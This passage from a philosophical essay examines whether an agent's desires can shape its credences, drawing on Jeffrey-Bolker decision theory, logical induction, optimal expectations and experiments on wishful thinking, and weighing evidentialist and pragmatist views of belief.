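A deeper version of the problem has nothing to do with money. It arises in a theory of decision that Jeffrey developed, in which an agent ranks propositions by how glad it would be to learn that they are true. The value V(X) of a proposition is its desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is an average weighted by the agent's credences:

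V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which a ranking of propositions fits some credences and values related in this way. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, also restates his theorem on how far the ranking determines them. It does not determine them completely. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets it out, if P and V fit an agent's preferences, so do

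P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d) and V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any constants a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the propositions in the same order of preference.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, so that the new credence in T is still 1.
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X that is not a contradiction, so that no credence falls to 0 or below.

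If c is 0, the credences stay the same and only the scale of value changes, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If c is positive, the transformation multiplies each credence by a factor that rises with desirability, so the new credences fit the definition of wishful belief.

For example, suppose a neutral agent thinks a good state and a bad state are equally likely and gives them values of 1 and −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. T has a value of 0, so all three conditions hold as long as every value is above −2.

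| | Neutral credence | Neutral value | Hopeful credence | Hopeful value | Credence × value, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Bad state | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

The hopeful agent thinks the good state three times as likely as the bad one, but would mind the bad state three times as much as it would enjoy the good one. These two differences from the other agent cancel out, because V′ = V/(0.5V + 1) rises whenever V does. The two agents therefore rank every proposition in the same order, including those about what they might do, and would always make the same choices.

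Credences other than 0.75 can fit the same choices. If every way for the good state to come about is worth 1 and every way for the bad state to come about is worth −1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the credence in the good state can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent could be an optimist, a pessimist or anything in between. But if the agent also has prospects worth 10 and −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the credence in the good state must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the choices determine the credences exactly.

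Broome's account also implies that X keeps its old credence if the agent would be indifferent to learning X, so that V(X) equals V(T). Preferences therefore fix the agent's beliefs about neutral matters, and allow different credences only where the agent has something to hope or fear.

Even there, choices can reveal something about beliefs. Suppose Hugo would rather learn that he has won first prize in a raffle than second prize, but would rather learn "second prize or nothing" than "first prize or nothing". He must then think second prize more likely than first. If he thought first prize at least as likely, learning "first prize or nothing" would give him at least as much hope of having won, and of a better prize, so he would prefer to learn that. Second prize is more likely than first on every pair of credences and values that fits his preferences.

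### Umbrellas that predict the weather

The hopeful agent begins to look strange when the transformation is applied to acts. Suppose a neutral agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, has not yet decided whether to take an umbrella, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. The same transformation, with c = 0.5 and d = 1, produces these credences:

| | Neutral value | Hopeful credence |
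|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | 1 | 0.375 |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Rain, umbrella | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rain, no umbrella | −1.6 | 0.05 |

Both agents take the umbrella. But the hopeful agent's credence that the weather will stay dry is 0.88 given that it leaves the umbrella at home and 0.57 given that it takes the umbrella, so it treats leaving the umbrella behind as evidence of good weather. The neutral agent's credence is 0.5 either way.

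An observer who insists that umbrellas are no evidence about the weather can therefore reject the hopeful description. The exercise test relied on a similar assumption, that the ticket Grace holds is no evidence about whether she will recover. The statistician Leonard Savage built such independence into his theory of decision, which does yield unique credences. Savage's agents must have preferences about acts that attach any outcome to any state of the world. Broome objects that many of these acts are impossible, since the toss of a coin cannot determine tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it did not need such gambles.

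Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection to Peter Fishburn's theory, which requires acts whose outcomes can offset any difference in value between states. Such an act would have to leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace, and no such act exists. The problem is worst for the strongest wishes and fears, because the more two states differ in value, the harder it is to find outcomes that would offset the difference.

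### Is there a fact about which agent is hopeful?

One response is to accept that the division between credence and value is partly arbitrary. We can draw each proposition as an arrow, with its credence as the horizontal distance and its credence times its value as the vertical distance. When two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. The agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope, and the transformation redraws the axes without changing the order of the slopes. On this reading, the agent's pattern of preferences is real, but observers separate it into beliefs and values for convenience.

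On a more radical reading, credence is part of preference. An agent's starting credences express how much weight it gives to what happens in each possible world, much as its values express what it wants to happen there. If so, there is no further fact about whether the agent in the example is hopeful or neutral. An agent also could not be at fault for letting its desires influence its credences, because its credences would already be partly desires. Defenders add that credence is still not arbitrary, because only one set of credences fits an agent's preferences and values.

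Critics reply that this is a mathematical curiosity. They find it unsurprising that a ranking of propositions alone doesn't determine beliefs, and they argue that calling one of the numbers a probability doesn't make it a degree of belief.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, accepts Jeffrey's account of rational preference but denies that preferences fix everything a person believes. If rational agents could have only the beliefs that their preferences force on them, someone with mild desires could not have an opinion about whether a very welcome thing was more likely than a very unwelcome one, but someone with stronger desires could. Joyce finds this absurd. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and regard one thing as evidence for another.

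Joyce therefore treats comparisons of confidence, such as being more confident of X than of Y, as facts about the agent in their own right. They must agree with whatever the agent's preferences already settle, as in the raffle, and they must also obey their own axioms. Joyce shows that without these axioms, an agent with bounded values could be more confident of X than of Y, and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y, without any fault in its preferences. With suitable axioms, a theorem by C. Villegas yields a single probability function.

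Choosing between the agents in the first table takes much less than a full ranking. If an agent is as confident of the good state as of the bad one, then 0.5(1 + c) must equal 0.5(1 − c), so c is 0 and the agent is neutral. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) list judgments of equal confidence, comparative probabilities and unbounded values among the additions that make the credences unique. Grace's acceptance of the published figure for the blood test served the same purpose. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* also treats confidence and preference as separate facts, but it places as few conditions as possible on confidence alone and derives unique probabilities partly from how the two are connected.

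Joyce's reply seems right about what belief is. Hugo would be less surprised to recover than Grace would, so they differ even if they always bet the same way. But with Joyce's solution, we can no longer identify the wish from bets. An observer has to ask Hugo how confident he is, and paying him for an honest answer would bring back the question of how much the money is worth to him when he is sick and when he is healthy.

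### A hundred tosses

The case for treating hope and value as interchangeable is strongest for a single event. When the same kind of hope recurs across many events, the neutral agent needs increasingly strange values to keep matching the hopeful agent's behaviour.

Suppose a neutral agent watches 100 tosses of a fair coin, and each head is worth 1 to it and each tail −1. The worst series, all tails, is worth −100, so c must be less than 0.01. The transformation can then raise the agent's credence in heads on any toss from 0.5 to at most 0.505. With a million tosses, the limit is 0.5000005. No agent with these preferences can be described as having credence 0.75 in heads on every toss.

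The neutral agent would imitate an agent with credence 0.75 in heads on each toss, independently of the others, only if the factor cV + d tripled whenever a tail became a head. With c = 0.5 and d = 1 as before, it would have to value ten tails in a row at about −2 and ten heads at about 113, and few agents who merely like heads have values like these.

Money gives a more direct test. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a day, and a ticket pays a dollar if it lands heads. An agent that always pays 75 cents for the ticket loses an average of 25 cents a toss, while an agent that pays 50 cents breaks even. The first agent might claim that its credence in heads is 0.5 and that a dollar is worth three times as much to it when the coin lands heads. That could be true if it had to spend each day's winnings the same day. But if it can save, it can keep a dollar from a day of tails and spend it after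 the next heads, so one toss should hardly change what a dollar is worth to it. Grace could give this explanation because her recovery is a one-time matter, and she cannot move money from the outcome where she is ill to the one where she is well.

The agent's response to repeated tosses also separates the two explanations. If it pays 75 cents because it expects heads three times in four, and it learns from what it sees, its price should fall as about half the tosses land heads. Its price should stay the same if it instead values dollars more after heads.

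### Paying every trader in the same dollar

Logical induction avoids the problem by definition, because its criterion compares the dollar value of a trader's holdings across plausible worlds, regardless of what a dollar is worth to the agent in each. Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore treat prices as credences, but the criterion would not show that a particular agent's prices reflected only its beliefs.

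Weighting each world by what money is worth to the agent there would not correct for this. Suppose each world gets a fixed weight between 1 and 3, and we multiply the value of every trader's holdings in that world by its weight. If a trader's possible losses never exceeded some fixed sum before the weighting, they never exceed three times that sum after it, and unlimited gains remain unlimited. Exactly the same markets would therefore be logical inductors, and by the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, the price of a bet on a fair coin would still converge to 50 cents, even if the agent valued money three times as much in the worlds it hoped for.

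The result would be different if the weight changed from bet to bet. If a dollar from each toss counted three times when that toss landed heads, a trader who sold tickets at 75 cents would lose 25 × 3 = 75 cents on a head and gain 75 cents on a tail, so it would make no steady profit. An agent could then keep its price at 75 cents forever, because the weights would be chosen to suit its wishes. The criterion rules this out for settled sentences by using ordinary dollars.

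Bets in ordinary dollars can't separate a wish from a belief when the sentence is never settled. The agent that permanently pays 99 cents for a ticket on "the search stops" may be almost certain that the search for a contradiction in arithmetic will stop. Or its credence may be 0.5, with a dollar worth 99 times as much to it in worlds where the search stops, since 0.5 × 99 / (0.5 × 99 + 0.5) is also 0.99. The process will never settle the bet, so no one can tell from the agent's wins and losses which explanation is correct.

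## Would an agent use this freedom, and which further rules would remove it?

A logical inductor may price "the search stops" at 99 cents forever, but nothing in the theory biases it toward that price. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm takes in proofs and traders' orders, but no information about what the agent wants. If its list of traders includes one that buys tickets on welcome sentences, it also includes one that sells them. Radical probabilism likewise restricts changes of credence without mentioning desires. To become wishful, an agent needs an extra step, such as conditioning on "my hope is true, or the tosses came out as r", and a reason to take it.

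On the usual account of rational choice, an agent has no such reason. If it cares only about how things turn out, and its beliefs do not themselves affect that, a false hope can make its choices worse but not better.

### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, give agents a reason to use this freedom by assuming that they enjoy good prospects in advance. An agent's credences then determine both how much it looks forward to the future and what it chooses, while the true probabilities determine what it actually gets. The model assigns each agent the credences that maximize its expected well-being, where well-being is average happiness over all periods. With one period for choosing and one for receiving the result, expected well-being is half of what the agent expects to get plus half of what it really gets on average.

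Suppose Julia has applied for a job abroad, and her true chance of getting it is 0.5. She divides her savings between preparing to move and improving her present home, and she wastes whatever she spends on the wrong outcome. Spending a share x of her savings on the right outcome is worth ln x to her (the natural logarithm), and the job itself is worth 1. If her credence in getting the job is q, her best plan is to spend the share q on the move. She then expects

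q(1 + ln q) + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

but on average she gets

0.5(1 + ln q) + 0.5 ln(1 − q).

Compared with a credence of 0.5, hope has these effects:

| Julia's credence | Gain in what she expects | Loss in what she gets | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0102 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |
| 0.52 | 0.0208 | 0.0008 | 0.0200 |
| 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.80 | 0.493 | 0.223 | 0.270 |
| 0.99 | 1.127 | 1.614 | −0.487 |

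Doubling the bias from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. Julia's spending plan is the best possible at a credence of 0.5, so a slightly different plan is almost as good. Brunnermeier and Parker call the gain first-order and the loss second-order, and conclude that a small optimistic bias typically makes an agent better off. In Julia's case, the best credence is about 0.85.

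The best credence falls as mistakes do more harm. If Julia's savings mattered ten times as much to her and the job mattered the same, it would be about 0.70. If her savings mattered a hundred times as much, it would be about 0.60. But if none of her choices depended on her credence, hope would do no harm and the best credence would be 1. The same is true for an agent that bases no choices on a sentence that is never settled. The motive for wishful belief is therefore strongest where logical induction allows the most freedom.

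Agents of this kind also satisfy radical probabilism. The model fixes their credences once, in line with the axioms of probability, and they then condition on what they learn, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Brunnermeier and Parker add that they are "harder to exploit than agents with fixed biases", since their bias responds to how harmful mistakes would be. By the standard of logical induction, though, Julia would be exploitable if she kept applying for such jobs and always had a credence of 0.85.

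The desires behind these credences can depend on what the agent has bet on. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model of a market, identical investors with the same information gamble against each other because a bet in either direction gives them something to look forward to. Some buy a risky asset and become hopeful that it will rise, while others sell it and become hopeful that it will fall.

In the model, an agent whose well-being depends only on outcomes has no motive for wishful beliefs. Julia also could not use the model to choose her own credence, because she would have to know that her true chance was 0.5 to work out that 0.85 was best. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore treat the bias as the result of an unconscious process that the agent cannot inspect.

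### Do higher stakes curb wishful thinking?

If people weigh the pleasure of hope against what they lose by being wrong, a larger reward for accuracy should make them less wishful. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, a series of experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. One direction, which varied between trials, meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and the other meant no shock. The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, so misreading a dangerous pattern could bring only a few seconds of relief. Participants correctly identified 72.3 percent of the safe patterns but only 68.6 percent of the dangerous ones.

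Raising the prize for accuracy from €1 to €20 did not significantly reduce this gap. In a second experiment, 221 people online risked losing money instead of getting a shock. The gap was 16.6 percentage points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence, and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. A third experiment, with 426 people, raised the prize from 5 pence to £10, again with no significant effect on the gap. The participants did notice the prizes, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when more money was at stake.

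Engelmann and colleagues' own version of the trade-off predicts a gap in belief of

2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where σ is the strength of the person's anxiety, q is the chance of harm after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the harm is, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental cost of believing against the evidence. If λ were much larger than M, the prize would hardly matter. But the gap should still grow in proportion to Z. In the second experiment, a 50-fold increase in the possible loss, from 10 pence to £5, widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

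Larger prizes did help when people could get better evidence through effort. In a fourth experiment, 407 people judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and had up to 40 seconds to count them. Among the 38 percent who said they sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced the gap. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and had no significant gap to reduce. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may be a largely automatic process that goes as far as the evidence allows, regardless of the cost.

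The shock experiment also asked participants to state their credences, under a payment scheme that rewards honest answers regardless of a person's attitude to risk. Half of the patterns were dangerous, but the participants' average credence that they had seen a dangerous one was 48.57 percent. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it can't be explained by participants merely blurring their evidence. An agent that did only that, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, could not have changed its average credence.

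Engelmann and colleagues repeated the shock experiment with 50 more people and found the basic effect again. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people online, they compared losses with gains. Half of the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one kind of pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the other kind appeared. The possible payments were the same for both groups, but participants facing losses were about 14 points less accurate on the unwelcome patterns, while those facing gains were about 5 points more accurate on them. Some in the gains group may have been hedging, since a correct answer of "no gain" at least gave them a chance of the prize for accuracy.

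Older findings about gains have not held up as well. In an experiment in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), participants studied a chart of an asset's past prices and predicted a later price. They were paid a bonus for accuracy, plus a payment that rose with the price for some and fell for others. Those who gained from high prices made higher predictions, and the bias did not depend on the size of the accuracy bonus. In a later version of the paper, Mayraz explains such results with a model in which people act as if the states that pay them more are more likely. But Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate the experiment and found apparent pessimism instead. *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010) attributed both optimism and pessimism to people misinterpreting their arousal, but a replication by de Molière and Harris (2016)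 also failed.

The evidence that fear can make people wishful is thus better than the evidence that they weigh what they could lose by it. These experiments tested quick judgments with prizes of at most €20, so they provide little evidence about how people treat hopes that they have years to examine. An agent could still have the motive that Brunnermeier and Parker describe, so anyone who wants to forbid wishful beliefs needs a further rule.

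### Scoring credences for accuracy

One proposal is to judge credences by how close they come to the truth instead of by bets, usually with the same squared penalty used for forecasters. De Finetti showed that incoherent credences are always dominated under this penalty: some other credences have a lower total penalty whatever happens. For example, credences of 1/3 in heads and 1/3 in not-heads have a total penalty of 5/9 however the coin lands, while credences of 1/2 and 1/2 have a total of 1/2. Joyce later developed this into an argument for the axioms of probability that doesn't involve money.

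Since no money changes hands, the argument does not depend on what a dollar is worth to the agent. But nothing dominates a coherent credence, even a wishful one. Ben and Ada's credences about their joint grant are an example:

| | Penalty if they win | Penalty if they lose | Average Ben expects | Average Ada expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Ada's 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.3625 | 0.0475 |

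Ben's credence does better if they win, and Ada's does better if they lose. Ada and Ben each expect their own credence to do best. An agent with credence p expects a credence of x to have a penalty of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x equals p. A wishful agent that tries to be accurate therefore has no reason to change its mind.

A long record can show that Ben is too hopeful. If two of his forty applications succeed, his total penalty is 6.8, compared with 1.9 for someone whose credence was always 0.05. But traders can already exploit that kind of bias in an agent that never corrects it, and a sentence that is never settled gets no score.

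A more demanding version would require the credence with the smallest worst-case penalty. For a single yes-or-no question, that is 0.5, whatever the agent hopes. Ada would also have to give up her well-informed 0.05, unless the rule applied only to the credence an agent starts with, before any evidence arrives.

### Fixing the starting point

A symmetry rule gives equal credence to every possibility until the evidence distinguishes them. A simplicity rule, like the one in Solomonoff's theory, gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter programs. Either rule would apply to sentences that the deductive process never settles. If every agent had to use the same starting credences, agents with the same evidence would agree, however different their desires.

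But somebody has to choose the starting credences, and a wish can affect the choice. Suppose Ben appeals to symmetry and gives every possibility on his list the same credence. If he lists success and failure, success gets 1/2. If he lists success in the first round, success in the second round and failure, success gets 2/3. If he lists success and three stages at which the foundation might reject him, success gets 1/4. If he is hopeful, he can choose the second list because it gives success the highest credence.

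Simplicity has a similar problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a welcome hypothesis takes 30 bits in one language and 10 in another, its initial weight is about a million times greater in the second. Changing the language changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, so defenders can say that the choice matters little once there is enough evidence. But for a sentence that the deductive process never settles, enough evidence may never arrive.

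In logical induction, the rule would have to fix the procedure rather than the prices, since any constant set of prices is exploitable. For example, it could require every agent to run Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm with the same list of traders in the same order. An agent then couldn't move an optimistic trader to the front of the list or condition on its own hopes. Someone would still have to justify the order, and a shared order can also happen to be wrong in an agent's favour, as the old brochure was in Ben's.

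One could keep the agents' wishes out by choosing the language or the list before knowing what the agents would want. The simplicity of the hypotheses would be irrelevant, because this would work by making the starting credences independent of desires, which one could also require directly.

### Forbidding desires to matter

A direct ban would require an agent's credences to stay the same when its desires change but its evidence doesn't. This would rule out wishful belief in the dependence sense without settling which starting credences are right. Bets alone could not always show whether an agent obeyed the ban, because its betting prices might reflect how much it values money rather than its credences. But someone with access to the agent's program could run it twice, with the same evidence and different goals, and compare the credences.

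The ban does not guarantee accuracy. It still allows Ben to use the old brochure, because he would trust it regardless of what he wanted. Clara, whose hope corrected her pessimism, would have to lower her credence from an accurate 0.05 to 0.02.

It also removes useful beliefs that make themselves true. Fiona could safely have settled on a credence of 0 or 1 that the bakery would open, and her evidence did not favour either. If she may not choose between them based on her desires, she needs another method, such as a coin toss or a rule that picks the lower credence. Always picking the lower credence would keep every such bakery closed. Exempting events that the agent can influence would avoid this, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell influence from wishful thinking about its influence.

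Desires can also be evidence. A student may want to be a pianist partly because her early lessons went well, so her ambition is some evidence of her talent. Some psychologists have proposed that setting a goal gives people feelings that act as private information and systematically support the conclusions they want. Two people with the same starting beliefs but opposite goals could then both reason correctly from the same public evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed the experiments behind this proposal. They found that the results of the first three held up when participants who had failed attention checks were included, but they could not find the data for the fourth and could only partly reproduce the fifth. If the proposal is correct, we cannot always change a person's desires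 without changing her evidence, so it is unclear what the ban would require of her.

Finally, an agent can obey the ban and still let its desires decide what evidence to look for. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, who were optimistic but reluctant to be tested. Refusing a test does not raise a coherent agent's average credence in good news, because conservation of expected evidence applies to tests too. But it lets the agent stay moderately hopeful when the test would have made it certain of bad news. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover inquiry as well, and an agent could then no longer choose its questions by what it cared about.

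### Requiring the agent to endorse its beliefs

A less strict rule would let the agent judge the influence of its own desires, but require it to give up any credence whose causes it did not endorse on reflection. Radical probabilists similarly ask agents to trust only a virtuous epistemic process. The rule works well for agents who would disapprove of a belief if they discovered that it came from a wish.

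*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers a way to make endorsement precise. It studies agents that might modify themselves, including future AI systems, and says that an agent at one moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. By this standard, an agent endorses the process behind its credences if it would leave that process alone. The paper sketches a proof that an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks.

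Whether a wishful agent passes depends on what it wants from its credences. If it wants only accuracy, every coherent credence passes, because the agent expects its own credence to have the lowest penalty. Ben, for example, would refuse to replace his 0.4 with Ada's 0.05.

If the agent also values anticipation, the fairness assumption fails, because its beliefs then affect its well-being directly, through hope. Following the rule may then lead it to wishful thinking. Suppose Julia has an accurate credence of 0.5, and a pill would raise it to 0.85 and make her forget that she had taken it. By her own reckoning, the pill would increase her well-being, so she does not endorse staying at 0.5. Once she has taken it, she regards 0.85 as her true chance, and by the same calculation she should now have a credence of about 0.97. At every credence from 0.5 up to certainty, a slightly higher one looks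 better to her. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents avoid this escalation only because an unconscious process sets their credences once, using the true probabilities.

A further rule could allow the agent to consider only reasons that bear on whether the belief is true. But this rule assumes that no other reasons can justify a belief, which philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century.

### Is the remaining freedom a defect?

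Evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief. The mathematician William Clifford gave the classic example in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought him guilty even if the ship arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that evidence gives people reasons for belief whether or not the belief serves their goals. If somebody tells a woman how a film ends when she doesn't want to know, she has a reason to believe it, even though the belief only spoils her evening. If reasons for belief do not depend on goals, an agent's wish would give it no reason to raise a credence, even when nobody could profit from the increase, and rational belief would then require more than being unexploitable.

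Evidentialists still have to say which credence the evidence supports when there is very little of it. The rule "Do not go beyond the evidence" doesn't determine what price a logical inductor should give a sentence that the process will never settle, and the inductor has to give some price. Evidentialists therefore need an account of starting credences, which brings in the difficulties that symmetry and simplicity face.

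Pragmatists about belief think that practical reasons can count too. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James defended letting our desires decide a question only if the evidence cannot settle it, both answers are live possibilities for us, we cannot avoid choosing, and the choice is momentous. A sentence that the deductive process never settles may not meet the first condition, because there can be other evidence about it. Mathematicians have reasons outside Peano arithmetic for thinking it consistent, including proofs in stronger theories and long experience without a contradiction. An agent that took those reasons seriously could not appeal to James to defend its 99 percent confidence that the search will stop, even though logical induction permits that confidence.

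Susanna Rinard goes further than James, arguing that we should decide what to believe in the same way as we decide what to do. On her view, evidence usually matters a great deal, because people who ignore it tend to get less of what they want. But if a hope makes an agent's life better and leads to no bad choices, the agent may have good reason to keep it, and the freedom is not a defect. Critics object that people can't believe something just because somebody offers to pay them. Rinard replies that belief for practical reasons is possible, and that people can at least influence their beliefs indirectly, by choosing their company or what they read.

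Rinard can agree with Clifford about the shipowner, because the danger to the passengers is a practical reason against his belief. They disagree about a private hope that affects no decision. Clifford denied that any belief is so harmless. He thought each careless belief makes a person more credulous about everything else. A logical inductor can avoid this, since it can assign a wishful probability to a sentence that is never settled without doing the same for sentences that are. People may find it harder to keep their wishful beliefs from affecting the rest.
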